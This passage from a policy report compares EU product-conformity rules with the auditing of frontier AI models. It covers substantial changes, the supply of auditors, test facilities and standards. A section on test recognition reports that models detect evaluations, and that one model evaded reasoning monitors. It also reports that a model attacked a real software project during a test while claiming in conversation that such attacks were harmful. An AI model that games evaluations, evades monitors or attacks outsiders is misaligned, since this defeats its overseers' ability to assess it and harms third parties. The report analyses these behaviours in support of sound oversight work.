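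The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43 (European Union, 2024), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider distributes the modified system further or the current user keeps it. However, under Recital 128, changes in the performance of a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

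This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess what later.

CERRE also gives an example of how a planned change can go wrong. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set the ward alarms. The provider of the scoring system updates it under a plan declared in advance, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. But the developers of the ward alarm tested it with the old scores, so it may now work less well, although nobody has changed it. The hospital's risk may therefore have changed substantially even though no single system has.

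The Code of Practice handles change by comparing a model with a reference model and exempting it if it is "similarly safe or safer". But if each version of Heron is only slightly more capable than the last, and each becomes the reference for the next, the tenth version might be far more capable than anything an outsider has tested. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a full risk assessment for newer reference models.

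Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

How often auditors check would also depend on what they are checking. They could review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave rapidly changing settings to automated monitoring. Aviation and information security have comparable systems, but the AI field has not yet agreed on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

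### A fine-tune, a new tool and a larger thinking budget

The table shows how these rules differ when applied to three ordinary changes to Heron. The rules apply only by analogy, because the CRA's is about cybersecurity and the AI Act's is about high-risk systems. A thinking budget is the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers.

| Change | CRA: substantial modification | AI Act: planned in advance | Code: "similarly safe" | Expiry by stated conditions |
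|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on virology papers | New assessment if the risk rises, which is likely | No new assessment if the first one covered this kind of training | Fails if biology scores rise materially | The certificate does not cover the new version |
| Tool for running code and sending emails | New assessment if the risk rises, which is likely | No new assessment if the plan named the tool and the assessor tested it | No clear answer, because the model is the same | Lapses if the certificate lists the permitted tools |
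| Tenfold larger thinking budget | New assessment if the risk rises, which only tests can show | No new assessment below a ceiling that the assessor tested | No clear answer, because the model is the same | Lapses above the budget stated in the certificate |

If a drug company fine-tunes Heron on its own virology papers, the CRA's approach would make the drug company responsible as the manufacturer of the resulting model. The company might know a lot about viruses but lack Alder's records and the staff to test a frontier model. If Alder had published the weights, thousands of people could make such changes, and most would never contact an assessor.

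Rules that depend on a product's purpose are hard to apply when a model gains new tools. CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant whose provider adds the ability to plan and use other software. Inside a company's systems, the assistant might begin to do things that the AI Act treats as high-risk, although nobody chose it for those tasks. CERRE also points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare the changed version with. A pre-release audit of Heron would at least create that baseline.

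An increase in the thinking budget is the easiest change to overlook, because Alder would alter only a number in a settings file, and the product's weights, purpose and appearance would stay the same. Yet the extra reasoning might let Heron complete a cyberattack that it previously left unfinished. Of the four rules, expiry deals with this best, because software can monitor the budget. Alder could avoid frequent lapses by having the assessor test Heron at ten times its launch budget, which would leave room for later increases. This would not help with open weights, since users can set the budget themselves.

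The rules must also specify what happens when a certificate lapses. If Alder had to withdraw Heron at once, it might put off urgent repairs for fear of triggering a review. The CRA avoids this by exempting updates that only lower the risk from a new review. For AI, that exemption would suit a stricter filter better than a retrained model, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it behaves on other requests.

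### Models that never reach the market

The CRA applies only to products that someone supplies commercially to distributors or users in the EU. If Alder kept Heron for its own engineers, it would not need a certificate under a law with the same scope, however capable the model was.

Tying the assessment to release makes sense for a router, because a prototype in a laboratory endangers hardly anyone. But a frontier model can do harm even when only its developer uses it. Someone could steal it, or it could damage the company's own systems if it writes code and runs experiments there with wider permissions than the public version has. Developers may also use their strongest models internally well before releasing them, so the assessment could come months after the risk began.

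Full quality assurance lets the notified body examine some of a manufacturer's internal work by visiting development sites and inspecting design records. But the purpose of these checks is to assess products that the manufacturer intends to sell. CERRE lists when internal use becomes "placing on the market" among the practical questions that the AI Act's definitions raise.

The CRA also lets manufacturers release alpha and beta versions before the conformity assessment, provided they assess the risks first and keep the software available only as long as it takes to test it and gather feedback. This is sensible for most software, but a frontier developer could call its newest model a "research preview" and let millions of people use it for half a year.

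An AI law could avoid both gaps by tying the assessment to an event earlier than sale, such as the first time a developer lets a model above the threshold act on its internal systems without a person approving each step. Assessing every experimental version would be unworkable, since a developer may produce hundreds during a single training run. A quality-system audit could instead check how the developer decides which versions its staff may use, and for what. Brundage and colleagues include internal use in their audits from the start, but below AAL-3 the auditor would see only part of it.

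### Models that recognise tests

An assessor tests a model to predict how it will behave in use. Unlike a helmet, a model may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as a fictional company with three employees, and behave better than it otherwise would, so the test result may not carry over to use.

Evidence that models recognise tests grew in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's analysis of its July test of Claude Mythos 5 found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario but more often generated statements that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or better at detecting tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, also described more signs that the model could detect when it was under evaluation.

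Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. When the institute repeated its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. A model's statement that "this is a test" may also be wrong, or may have no effect on what it does. The possibility of recognition makes a good result harder for an assessor to interpret, but does not make a bad result less worrying.

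Assessors can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, but this helps only until models get better at noticing the remaining differences. Assessors can also look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, which is part of the work at AAL-2 and requires more than black-box access. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but less dependable. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

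The Code of Practice requires signatories to use evaluation methods that minimise deception by the model and bring out its full abilities. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists measures such as fine-tuning, extra tools and more computing power at run time. These measures are better for assessing a model's abilities than for predicting its behaviour. An assessor can train Heron to perform as well as it can on a hacking task, but training it to behave as though it were unobserved is much harder, and success would be difficult to confirm.

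A different reply is to rely less on the model's good behaviour. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls around a model can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies. An assessor could therefore assume that Heron will misbehave, and test whether Alder's monitoring would detect and stop it. The assessor could instruct Heron to attempt sabotage, so the result would depend on how hard Heron tried and how well Alder's controls worked, rather than on whether Heron had recognised the test. After release, Alder would still have to compare Heron's behaviour in real use with its behaviour in the tests, and a marked difference should make the certificate lapse.

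## Are there enough competent assessors?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) needs a new group of assessors by December 2027, and they have been slow to appear. Its rules on notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. On 8 September, NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies, still listed none for the CRA, according to *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started to Apply* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Frontier AI already has some assessors, but whether there are enough depends on how thorough each audit is and how often a developer needs one.

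Under the CRA, member states must "strive to ensure" a sufficient number of notified bodies by 11 December 2026, but the law does not specify a number. *Workshop on the EU Cyber Resilience Act 30 March 2026*, an event page from European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, reported an expectation that enough would be operating before December. Designating each body takes months (cyberresilienceact.eu), so there are unlikely to be many by the target date.

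### How an assessor becomes a notified body

Finland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, divides the process into five steps:

1. The candidate applies to the national accreditation body.
2. The accreditation body assesses the candidate's competence and decides whether to accredit it.
3. The candidate applies to the notifying authority.
4. The authority checks that the candidate meets the CRA's requirements, relying on the accreditation, and notifies the Commission.
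5. The Commission publishes the new body's details.

Article 43 of the Cyber Resilience Act gives the Commission and the other member states two weeks to object to an accredited candidate assessor, and two months if the candidate has no accreditation.

All member states intend to rely on accreditation, according to the minutes of a June meeting, the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products with Digital Elements* (2026). An accreditation body would normally check whether a candidate assessor can apply the relevant product standards, but the first CRA standard came out only on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The Commission has therefore suggested ways to accredit candidates on some other basis. Missing standards also increase demand for assessors, because they push class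 I products towards notified bodies.

Germany has planned for the possibility that accreditation is too slow. A bill from the federal government (Bundesregierung), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), would make the Federal Office for Information Security the notifying authority. The national accreditation body would normally assess candidates, but the Federal Office could do so itself if accreditation left too few notified bodies.

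The German bill budgets 19,200 working hours a year for notification and 25,600 for the Federal Office's own assessments of candidates. At 1,600 hours per person, that is 12 and 16 full-time jobs, so supervising the assessors also takes skilled staff. Löw (2026) reported in *CRA-Gesetz* that the government wanted these provisions to take effect on 11 June, but the Bundestag did not pass the law until mid-October.

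Companies seem interested in doing assessments. About 300 representatives of assessment bodies attended a Commission event in April, although several may have come from the same firm and not all will apply. Participants at the June meeting expected most requests to be for type examination. They also warned that makers of default-tier products might choose an outside assessment. These voluntary requests could lengthen the wait for firewall makers, who are required to use an outside assessor.

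### What ENISA expects assessors to know

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) to help national authorities judge candidates consistently. Under this guidance, every evaluator needs a grounding in cybersecurity, product development, common vulnerabilities and risk assessment, while detailed knowledge of the product, current technology and the law can be spread across the team. The person who reviews the report must also understand most of these subjects, but must not have worked on the evaluation.

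A team can also include technical experts who don't have an evaluator's skills, provided an evaluator supervises them. This rule would suit frontier AI because a virologist could judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen without first learning how to run an audit.

ENISA gives several examples of how assessors could qualify. An auditor of quality systems could qualify with a master's degree in cybersecurity and two years as a junior auditor. Someone with a bachelor's degree in a related field would need six years of practice, including two as a junior auditor. A penetration tester, who attacks products to find their weaknesses, could qualify with a master's degree in computer science or electronics, training on the necessary equipment, and at least a year on the job covering three or more evaluations.

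These routes are too slow to produce many new auditors before the assessment duty begins. A graduate who became a junior auditor in June 2026 would finish the two years in June 2028, six months after the duty starts. Most of the first CRA auditors will therefore have to come from related work, such as assessing radio equipment or certifying products under the Common Criteria. The Commission was preparing a comparison of what assessors in those two fields would still need to learn.

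The guidance leaves much undecided. The harmonised standards should specify the technical skills needed for testing and inspection. Until those standards exist, ENISA ties the required skills to the method each notified body has chosen. Accreditation is "neither required nor necessarily sufficient" for designation, because each notifying authority sets its own requirements. Two countries could therefore accept assessors of quite different quality. The Commission plans to set up a group to make notified bodies interpret the rules consistently, but only once some of these bodies are operating.

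ENISA also advises caution about requiring particular degrees, since cybersecurity is a fairly young field and few courses teach conformity assessment. This advice applies even more to AI, because a regulator that required a degree in AI auditing would exclude nearly everyone who now does the work.

### The queue for medical devices

The EU introduced stricter rules for medical devices before the assessors were ready. In 2017, it replaced its directives with a regulation that required more clinical evidence and moved many products, including much medical software, into classes that need a notified body. The regulation also required every existing notified body to qualify again. More than 50 had worked under the old rules. The first to requalify, Britain's BSI, did so in January 2019, and only 36 bodies had qualified by late 2022.

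By October 2022, these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between then and May 2024, but notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones in total by that date. MedTech Europe, a manufacturers' association, reported in 2022 that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before.

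Staff shortages were only one cause. Joint teams from the Commission and several member states also had to examine each notified body before it could start work under the new rules, and the pandemic interrupted site visits. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, which took up assessors' time without producing certificates.

The EU relieved the pressure on notified bodies mainly by extending deadlines. In March 2023, it let many medical devices with old certificates stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. The number of notified bodies also grew to about 50 by 2025, but that took years. In December 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the five-year limit on certificates, which would leave notified bodies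 more time for new products.

The CRA provides a milder form of the same relief, since products already on the market in December 2027 need no assessment unless someone substantially modifies them. Frontier AI could not rely on either form of relief for long. Extending an old certificate keeps an established pacemaker available to patients, but a newly trained model has no certificate to extend and no record of safe use.

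TEAM-NB, an association of notified bodies, says few cybersecurity experts are available to help assess medical devices (Citeline, *How Harmonized Standards Are The Answer To EU Notified Body Cybersecurity Work*). Notified bodies under the CRA will compete for the same people.

### Who could audit frontier models

Probably no more than a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier models full-time. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, which made it one of the largest groups. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had dozens each. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in summer 2026. For comparison, the German government alone plans 141 new posts by 2029 to carry out the CRA, although most of those people will handle vulnerability reports and market surveillance.

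Headcounts overstate how many audits these organisations could do, because their staff also conduct research, build new tests and advise governments. A good software tester may never have interviewed a company's managers, and an experienced financial auditor may not know how to get a model to show its full abilities. Developers compete for many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would protect independence but further shrink the supply of assessors.

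One proposal is an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several levels of certification and endorsements for specialities. An auditor might, for example, hold an endorsement for cybersecurity but not for biology. An organisation that lacks the full range of skills could subcontract or form a consortium. The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

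European product law could supply part of such a programme. The preferred accreditation standards for the CRA are general ones, EN ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products and EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 for auditing management systems. An accreditation body could use both to check whether an AI auditor keeps proper records, manages its staff's skills and separates evaluation from the final decision. It would need its own AI specialists to check whether the auditor's tests were any good, and would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people.

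### A capacity estimate

A rough calculation shows which kinds of audit the present workforce could support. It rests on these assumptions:

- Ten developers each release four upper-tier models a year, which makes 40 releases. Ten is the middle of the range of 5 to 15 companies that the chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had in mind.
- A limited audit (AAL-1) takes eight people six weeks, or 48 person-weeks. A moderate one (AAL-2) takes twelve people twelve weeks, or 144 person-weeks. At $8,000 per person-week, they would cost about $380,000 and $1.15 million, which fits the cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues.
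- There are 300 specialists, who spend a third of their time on these audits. This is equivalent to 100 full-time auditors. At 44 working weeks a year, they supply 4,400 person-weeks.

If demand exceeds supply, a queue forms. Starting with no backlog, the wait for an audit to begin after one year would be:

Wait in months = 12 × (D − S) / S

D is the number of person-weeks the audits need in a year, and S is the number auditors can supply. The table shows the result for three kinds of audit duty, with half and twice the assumed workforce for comparison.

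| Audit duty | Person-weeks needed per year | 50 auditors | 100 auditors | 200 auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 for every release | 1,920 | No queue | No queue | No queue |
| AAL-2 for each developer once a year, plus AAL-1 for every release | 3,360 | 6 months | No queue | No queue |
| AAL-2 for every release | 5,760 | 19 months | 4 months | No queue |

If 100 auditors had to do an AAL-2 audit of every release, each model would wait four months for an audit that takes about three more. Leading developers can release a new model in less than half that time. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By the time the auditors finished, the developer might have two successors ready, and the queue would grow every year.

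The size of the upper tier matters as much as the size of the workforce. If a badly chosen threshold put 100 releases a year in the tier instead of 40, even the limited audits would need 4,800 person-weeks, and 100 auditors could not supply that many. A short screening test that removes ageing models from the tier would therefore do a lot to prevent a queue.

There can also be too few auditors in one speciality even when the total looks sufficient. Suppose only ten of the 100 auditors can judge biological risks, and each audit needs two of them for six weeks. Those ten could cover about 36 audits a year, so some of the 40 releases would have to wait even though other auditors were free.

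Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, and AI agents can already run many tests and read large numbers of records. If agents halved the staff time per audit, 100 auditors could examine every release at AAL-2 without a queue. But people would still have to conduct interviews, make final judgements and check the agents' work, especially if the agents ran on a model from the company under audit.

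### Would audits hold up releases?

Developers could reasonably object that even a well-staffed audit delays useful products. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month release cycle. A delay can also harm safety. In June, the European Commission told its CRA experts about frontier models with advanced abilities to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. While such a model waits for an audit, the people who defend hospitals and power grids cannot use it to find flaws in their software, and attackers may already have a comparable model.

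One reply is phased access, where the developer could give the model to a limited group of vetted customers, such as security teams, while the audit continues, and open it to the public afterwards. Defenders would get the model early, and the auditors could study real use. The rules would need firm limits on the number of users and the length of this phase, or the limited release could become a public one before the audit ended. Phased access would not work for open weights, because anyone who receives a copy can pass it on.

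Auditing the developer in advance would save more time. In the table's middle row, auditors examine each company thoroughly once a year and then spend six weeks on each new model. The yearly audit can take place at any time, so it doesn't delay a release. This combination needs about 40% fewer person-weeks than an AAL-2 audit of every release, and the auditors already know the company's staff and methods when they start on a new model. This arrangement resembles module H1 in the EU's general template for product laws.

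Countries could also accept one another's assessors. If the EU, Britain and the United States each required a separate audit, 40 releases would mean 120 audits. Even at AAL-1, these would need 5,760 person-weeks, and 100 auditors could not keep up. If all three accepted a single audit per release, that work would fall by two-thirds.

The CRA does not yet offer a model for recognising assessment work done outside the EU. Within the EU, a manufacturer can use a notified body from any member state. But participants at the June meeting were still asking whether notified bodies could accept test reports from laboratories outside the EU. The Commission said it explores mutual recognition agreements one country at a time. The question is more pressing for frontier AI because many of the experienced assessors work in Britain and the United States.

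These replies suggest that lawmakers should begin with the audits that the current workforce can carry out, and require deeper ones as it grows. A law that demanded AAL-2 for every release from the start would probably repeat the experience with medical devices, and lawmakers would then have to choose between blocking new models and postponing the requirement. None of these replies, however, justifies releasing a model before anyone has checked it for the gravest dangers.

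### Safe places to test

Competent assessors also need a safe test environment. During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had not agreed to take part.

When the institute later asked the model about such an attack in a separate conversation, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. An assessor who relied on those answers would have predicted the wrong behaviour, which is a strong reason to use tests in which the model can act. However, these tests can harm outsiders if the model can reach the real internet.

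A safer facility would contain copies of websites, code repositories and email services, with no connection to the originals. If a test needed live information, the facility could let the model read web pages but block it from sending anything until a person approved. Staff would watch the test and be able to stop it at once. They would also need a plan for warning anyone affected if something escaped.

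Isolation makes it easier for a model to detect a test. Assessors could allow real internet access for low-risk tasks and keep tests of hacking or sabotage inside the closed facility. Models could still detect the closed tests, but an assessor should accept a less certain result rather than put the public at risk.

Such facilities may be too expensive for a small audit firm. The German government has budgeted €7.5 million to set up a controlled environment under the CRA where manufacturers can test innovative products before selling them, and nearly €1.4 million a year to run it. A laboratory for frontier models would probably cost more because of the computing power involved. Several auditors could share a publicly funded laboratory, but one holding several companies' models without their safeguards would attract thieves, so it would need security at least as strong as the developers' own.

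## Can technical standards say what a safe model is?

Under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops the helmet, with a dummy head inside, so that it hits a steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second. The helmet fails if the head's peak acceleration exceeds 250 times that of gravity.

No standard sets a numerical threshold for when a frontier model is safe. Europe's standards organisations are still working on the CRA's standards and are already late, even though product cybersecurity is far better understood than frontier model safety.

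### From request to legal effect

EU law defines a standard as a technical specification for "repeated or continuous application" with which compliance is not compulsory, as Kamara (2025) notes. A harmonised standard goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, with a list of subjects and deadlines. The organisations can refuse it.
2. A technical committee writes a draft.
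3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies vote on it.
5. The standards organisation publishes the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law, and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. This is called citation.

A standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it. The European Union's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024), part of the CRA, applies the presumption to products that follow cited standards "or parts thereof", so the Commission can cite only part of a standard. A manufacturer that follows a published but uncited standard can still use it as evidence in its technical file, but the authorities do not have to presume that the product conforms.

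### The CRA's standards so far

The European Commission sent its request in February 2025, and the three organisations accepted it that April. The list has 41 entries, of which 15 are horizontal, meaning they apply to all kinds of product. The other 26 each correspond to one category of important or critical products. Some standards will cover several entries, and the Commission counts more than 30 standards in preparation.

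The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (July 2026) proposed extending the deadlines for the standards due in 2026 by two months because of "procedural and technical complexities". A trade article, IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that the Commission granted three months on 10 November, after the original deadlines had passed.

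| Subject | Entries | Original deadline | Deadline after the extension | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles and risk management | 1 | 30 August 2026 | About the end of November 2026 | Published on 18 November |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | 1 | 30 August 2026 | About the end of November 2026 | Past public enquiry |
| Security properties, such as safe default settings | 13 | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged | In preparation |
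| Listed product categories | 26 | 30 October 2026 | About the end of January 2027 | 17 ETSI drafts in the approval process, others at various stages |

When the organisations accepted the request, CEN and CENELEC committed to delivering harmonised standards at least a year before the CRA applies, that is, by 11 December 2026. The new deadline for the product standards is about seven weeks later.

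The standards published on 18 November are EN 40000-1-1, which defines terms, and EN 40000-1-2, which sets out principles. The second describes how a manufacturer should assess a product's risks and choose security measures, from design to the end of support. It went to public enquiry in October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), and was published 13 months later, 21 months after the Commission's request.

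Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity. In mid-November, IBF Solutions reported that there were no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2 and that EN 40000-1-3, which covers vulnerabilities, was the only horizontal standard expected to be cited. The November standards were the first published under the CRA, so manufacturers had no cited CRA standard to rely on in early December 2026.

EN 40000-1-2 was probably left out because it covers procedure. A manufacturer could follow every step of a risk assessment and still choose weak protection, so the authorities would have little basis for presuming that the product is secure. Another part, EN 40000-1-4, is to supply the security measures themselves, with different levels of implementation. Writers of a standard for frontier models would face the same difficulty, because most of what developers agree on today is also procedure.

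The product standards are more specific. ETSI released 17 final drafts in August 2026, covering 15 of the 19 class I categories and two of the four in class II. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that several of them require modern cryptography, secure default settings, updates after sale and a machine-readable list of the software components in the product. An assessor can check all of these. ETSI sent the drafts to 41 member organisations, with comment periods ending between mid-September and mid-November. It expected final versions by December, which leaves little time to deal with objections to the drafts with the latest deadlines.

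Makers of default-tier products will have to wait longer for their own standards. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the Commission is preparing a second request to fill gaps for products outside the lists. The delay matters less to these makers because they can assess their own products even without standards.

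### What a late standard does to manufacturers

Class I manufacturers have more to lose, because they can assess their own products only if they use a cited standard or one of its substitutes. The EU's earlier cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, such as phones, baby monitors and connected toys, give an idea of how long citation can take and what can go wrong.

CEN and CENELEC published the standards for those rules, the three parts of EN 18031, in August 2024. The Commission cited them in January 2025, five months later and six months before manufacturers had to comply. It had already postponed the rules by a year. The citation came with restrictions, which withhold the presumption of conformity in three main situations:

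- The product lets its user go without a password.
- The product is a toy or childcare device whose access controls do not ensure that a parent or guardian is in charge.
- The product handles money or virtual currency, and its maker relies only on the standard's criteria for secure updates.

A company whose baby monitor let parents skip the password could follow EN 18031 in full and still need a notified body to assess it. Redesigning the monitor to require a password would often be cheaper.

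Suppose the CRA's product standards are ready at the end of January 2027 and citation again takes five months. The maker of a password manager would then learn in late June, less than six months before the duty begins, whether it could assess its own product. If a restriction affected its product, it would have to find a notified body in the second half of 2027, along with every other company in the same position. A cautious company would book one earlier in case this happened, and these bookings would lengthen the queue even if the standards were on time.

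The radio equipment standards will not last long either. The EU is to repeal the radio rules on cybersecurity to avoid regulating the same products twice, and the European Commission then plans to delete the references to EN 18031. Many of the CRA's horizontal requirements build on those standards, so manufacturers can reuse much of the work they did to meet them, but they cannot carry over the presumption of conformity.

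### How the AI Act's standards fell behind

Under the CRA, the standards are late but the duties still start on the original date. Under the AI Act, lawmakers moved the duties.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects for high-risk AI systems, due by April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so only in October 2025. Drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), bias (prEN 18283), data set quality (prEN 18284) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) were further behind. Another draft, prEN 18229, covers matters such as logging and human oversight. In October 2025 the two organisations also adopted measures to speed up the work, including small groups to finish delayed drafts and the option to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without a second vote.

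In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other support were available, or on set final dates if they were still missing. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026 uses only fixed dates, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they bring back the risk that the duties will begin before the standards are ready.

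The amended AI Act also has a rule much like the CRA's for class I products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can now do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A missing standard on bias, for example, could force a manufacturer to use a notified body even if the standards for the rest of its product were complete.

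These standards concern systems with a stated use. A committee writing about a recruitment program can at least ask how often the program rejects qualified applicants and whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but a general-purpose model has no single task to measure.

### What could go into a frontier standard now

An assessor can check much of a developer's safety work, such as whether it keeps good records or protects its models from theft, without agreement on how dangerous a model may be.

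| Subject | Example of a requirement that an assessor could check | Existing material |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A report for each release that lists the versions tested, the results and who approved the release | The Code of Practice's model report |
| Security | Defences against named kinds of attacker, tested by people who try to copy the model | ETSI's EN 304 223 on AI security; five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND |
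| Incident handling | A first report to the authority within a fixed number of days | The Code's deadlines |
| Management | Written responsibilities, internal audits and correction of faults | ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems |
| Evaluation method | A stated number of attempts, reasoning budget and set of tools for every test | Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and government institutes |

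Incident handling is probably the easiest to turn into a standard. The Code of Practice already gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. An assessor could compare a company's internal logs with the dates of its reports.

Work on security is also well advanced, and it overlaps with the CRA's subject. RAND's security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A standard could describe each level, and the law could set which one a frontier developer must reach. The top level may be out of reach for any company at present, so a law that required it immediately would be a ban in practice.

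Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. The certificate concerns how the company organises its work on AI, not the safety of any particular model.

Evaluation methods need standards more urgently than the other subjects, because results from different testers are hard to compare. Even without agreement on what result is acceptable, a standard could require testers to report results for one attempt and for a hundred, test a version of the model without safeguards, state the statistical uncertainty, and look for signs that the model detected it was being tested.

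Two groups outside the official standards organisations have started on this. The Frontier Model Forum has published reports on how its members assess capabilities, set thresholds and build safeguards. The reports are a useful record of practice, but the companies that wrote them are the ones an auditor would examine. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, published its first standard, AEF-1, in late 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Without such a standard, a developer might dictate these terms by contract.

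Neither group can write a harmonised standard, since EU law reserves that to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but those three can adopt material from elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests the CRA's standards, lets them consider the work of other international consortia if it is freely accessible, performance-based and technology-neutral, and was developed in line with the EU's legal requirements for standards. A request for frontier AI standards could use the same terms.

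Standards should not include the test questions themselves. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and the European Commission warns in its request for the CRA's standards that people may demand access to them on this basis. If a standard contained the questions for a test on biological weapons, developers could train their models on those questions, and some might help an attacker. The standard could instead describe how to build and run the test, while the AI Office kept the questions.

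The Commission requires standards for the three categories of critical product to be drafted in a "restricted setting", open only to representatives of organisations established in the EU and other people who can effectively meet the EU's interests. Doing the same for frontier AI would protect sensitive material, but it could exclude many experts in Britain and the United States.

### Why nobody agrees on a pass mark

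A pass mark for a dangerous capability would need a quantity that testers can measure, a known link between that quantity and real harm, and a decision about how much harm is tolerable. The helmet standard has all three. The American standard for bicycle helmets sets a different limit, allowing 300 times the acceleration of gravity in a faster impact, but both limits are based on decades of research into head injuries.

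Developers have described their thresholds for biological weapons in words, without numerical cutoffs. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. A standard that used either wording would leave each assessor to decide how much help crosses the threshold.

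Tests do produce numbers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The usual measure of the model's contribution, called uplift, is the ratio of the two:

Uplift = score with the model / score without it = 63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

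A standard could in principle set a ceiling for this ratio, say 2 or 5. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the uplift could be as low as 50 / 38, or about 1.3, or as high as 76 / 12, or about 6.3. The same trial could therefore support a pass or a fail under either ceiling. Larger trials would narrow the range, but they cost more and take longer. They would also still assess written plans, and someone with a good plan may fail in the laboratory.

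Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but another company with the same evidence might have decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and no assessor could have cited a standard to prove that company wrong.

Pass marks for safeguards may come sooner than pass marks for capabilities. An assessor could require a developer's filters to block, for example, 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests, or to withstand attacks by a team of experts for a fixed number of hours. Both are measurable, but they would show only how hard the model is to misuse, not how much harm the misuse would do. They would also be worthless for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

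Any number would also need frequent revision. The first CRA standard took 21 months from request to publication, and a new edition of a cited standard needs a new citation before it has legal effect. A frontier standard would go out of date more slowly if it contained only the method and left the values to a separate document that an authority could update twice a year.

### The Code of Practice as a substitute

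Until a harmonised standard exists, the Code of Practice serves in its place, but following the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Drafting took about ten months, roughly half the time between the CRA request and its first published standard, and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the Code adequate in August 2025. The European Union's July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties on general-purpose models, monitor how well it works and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

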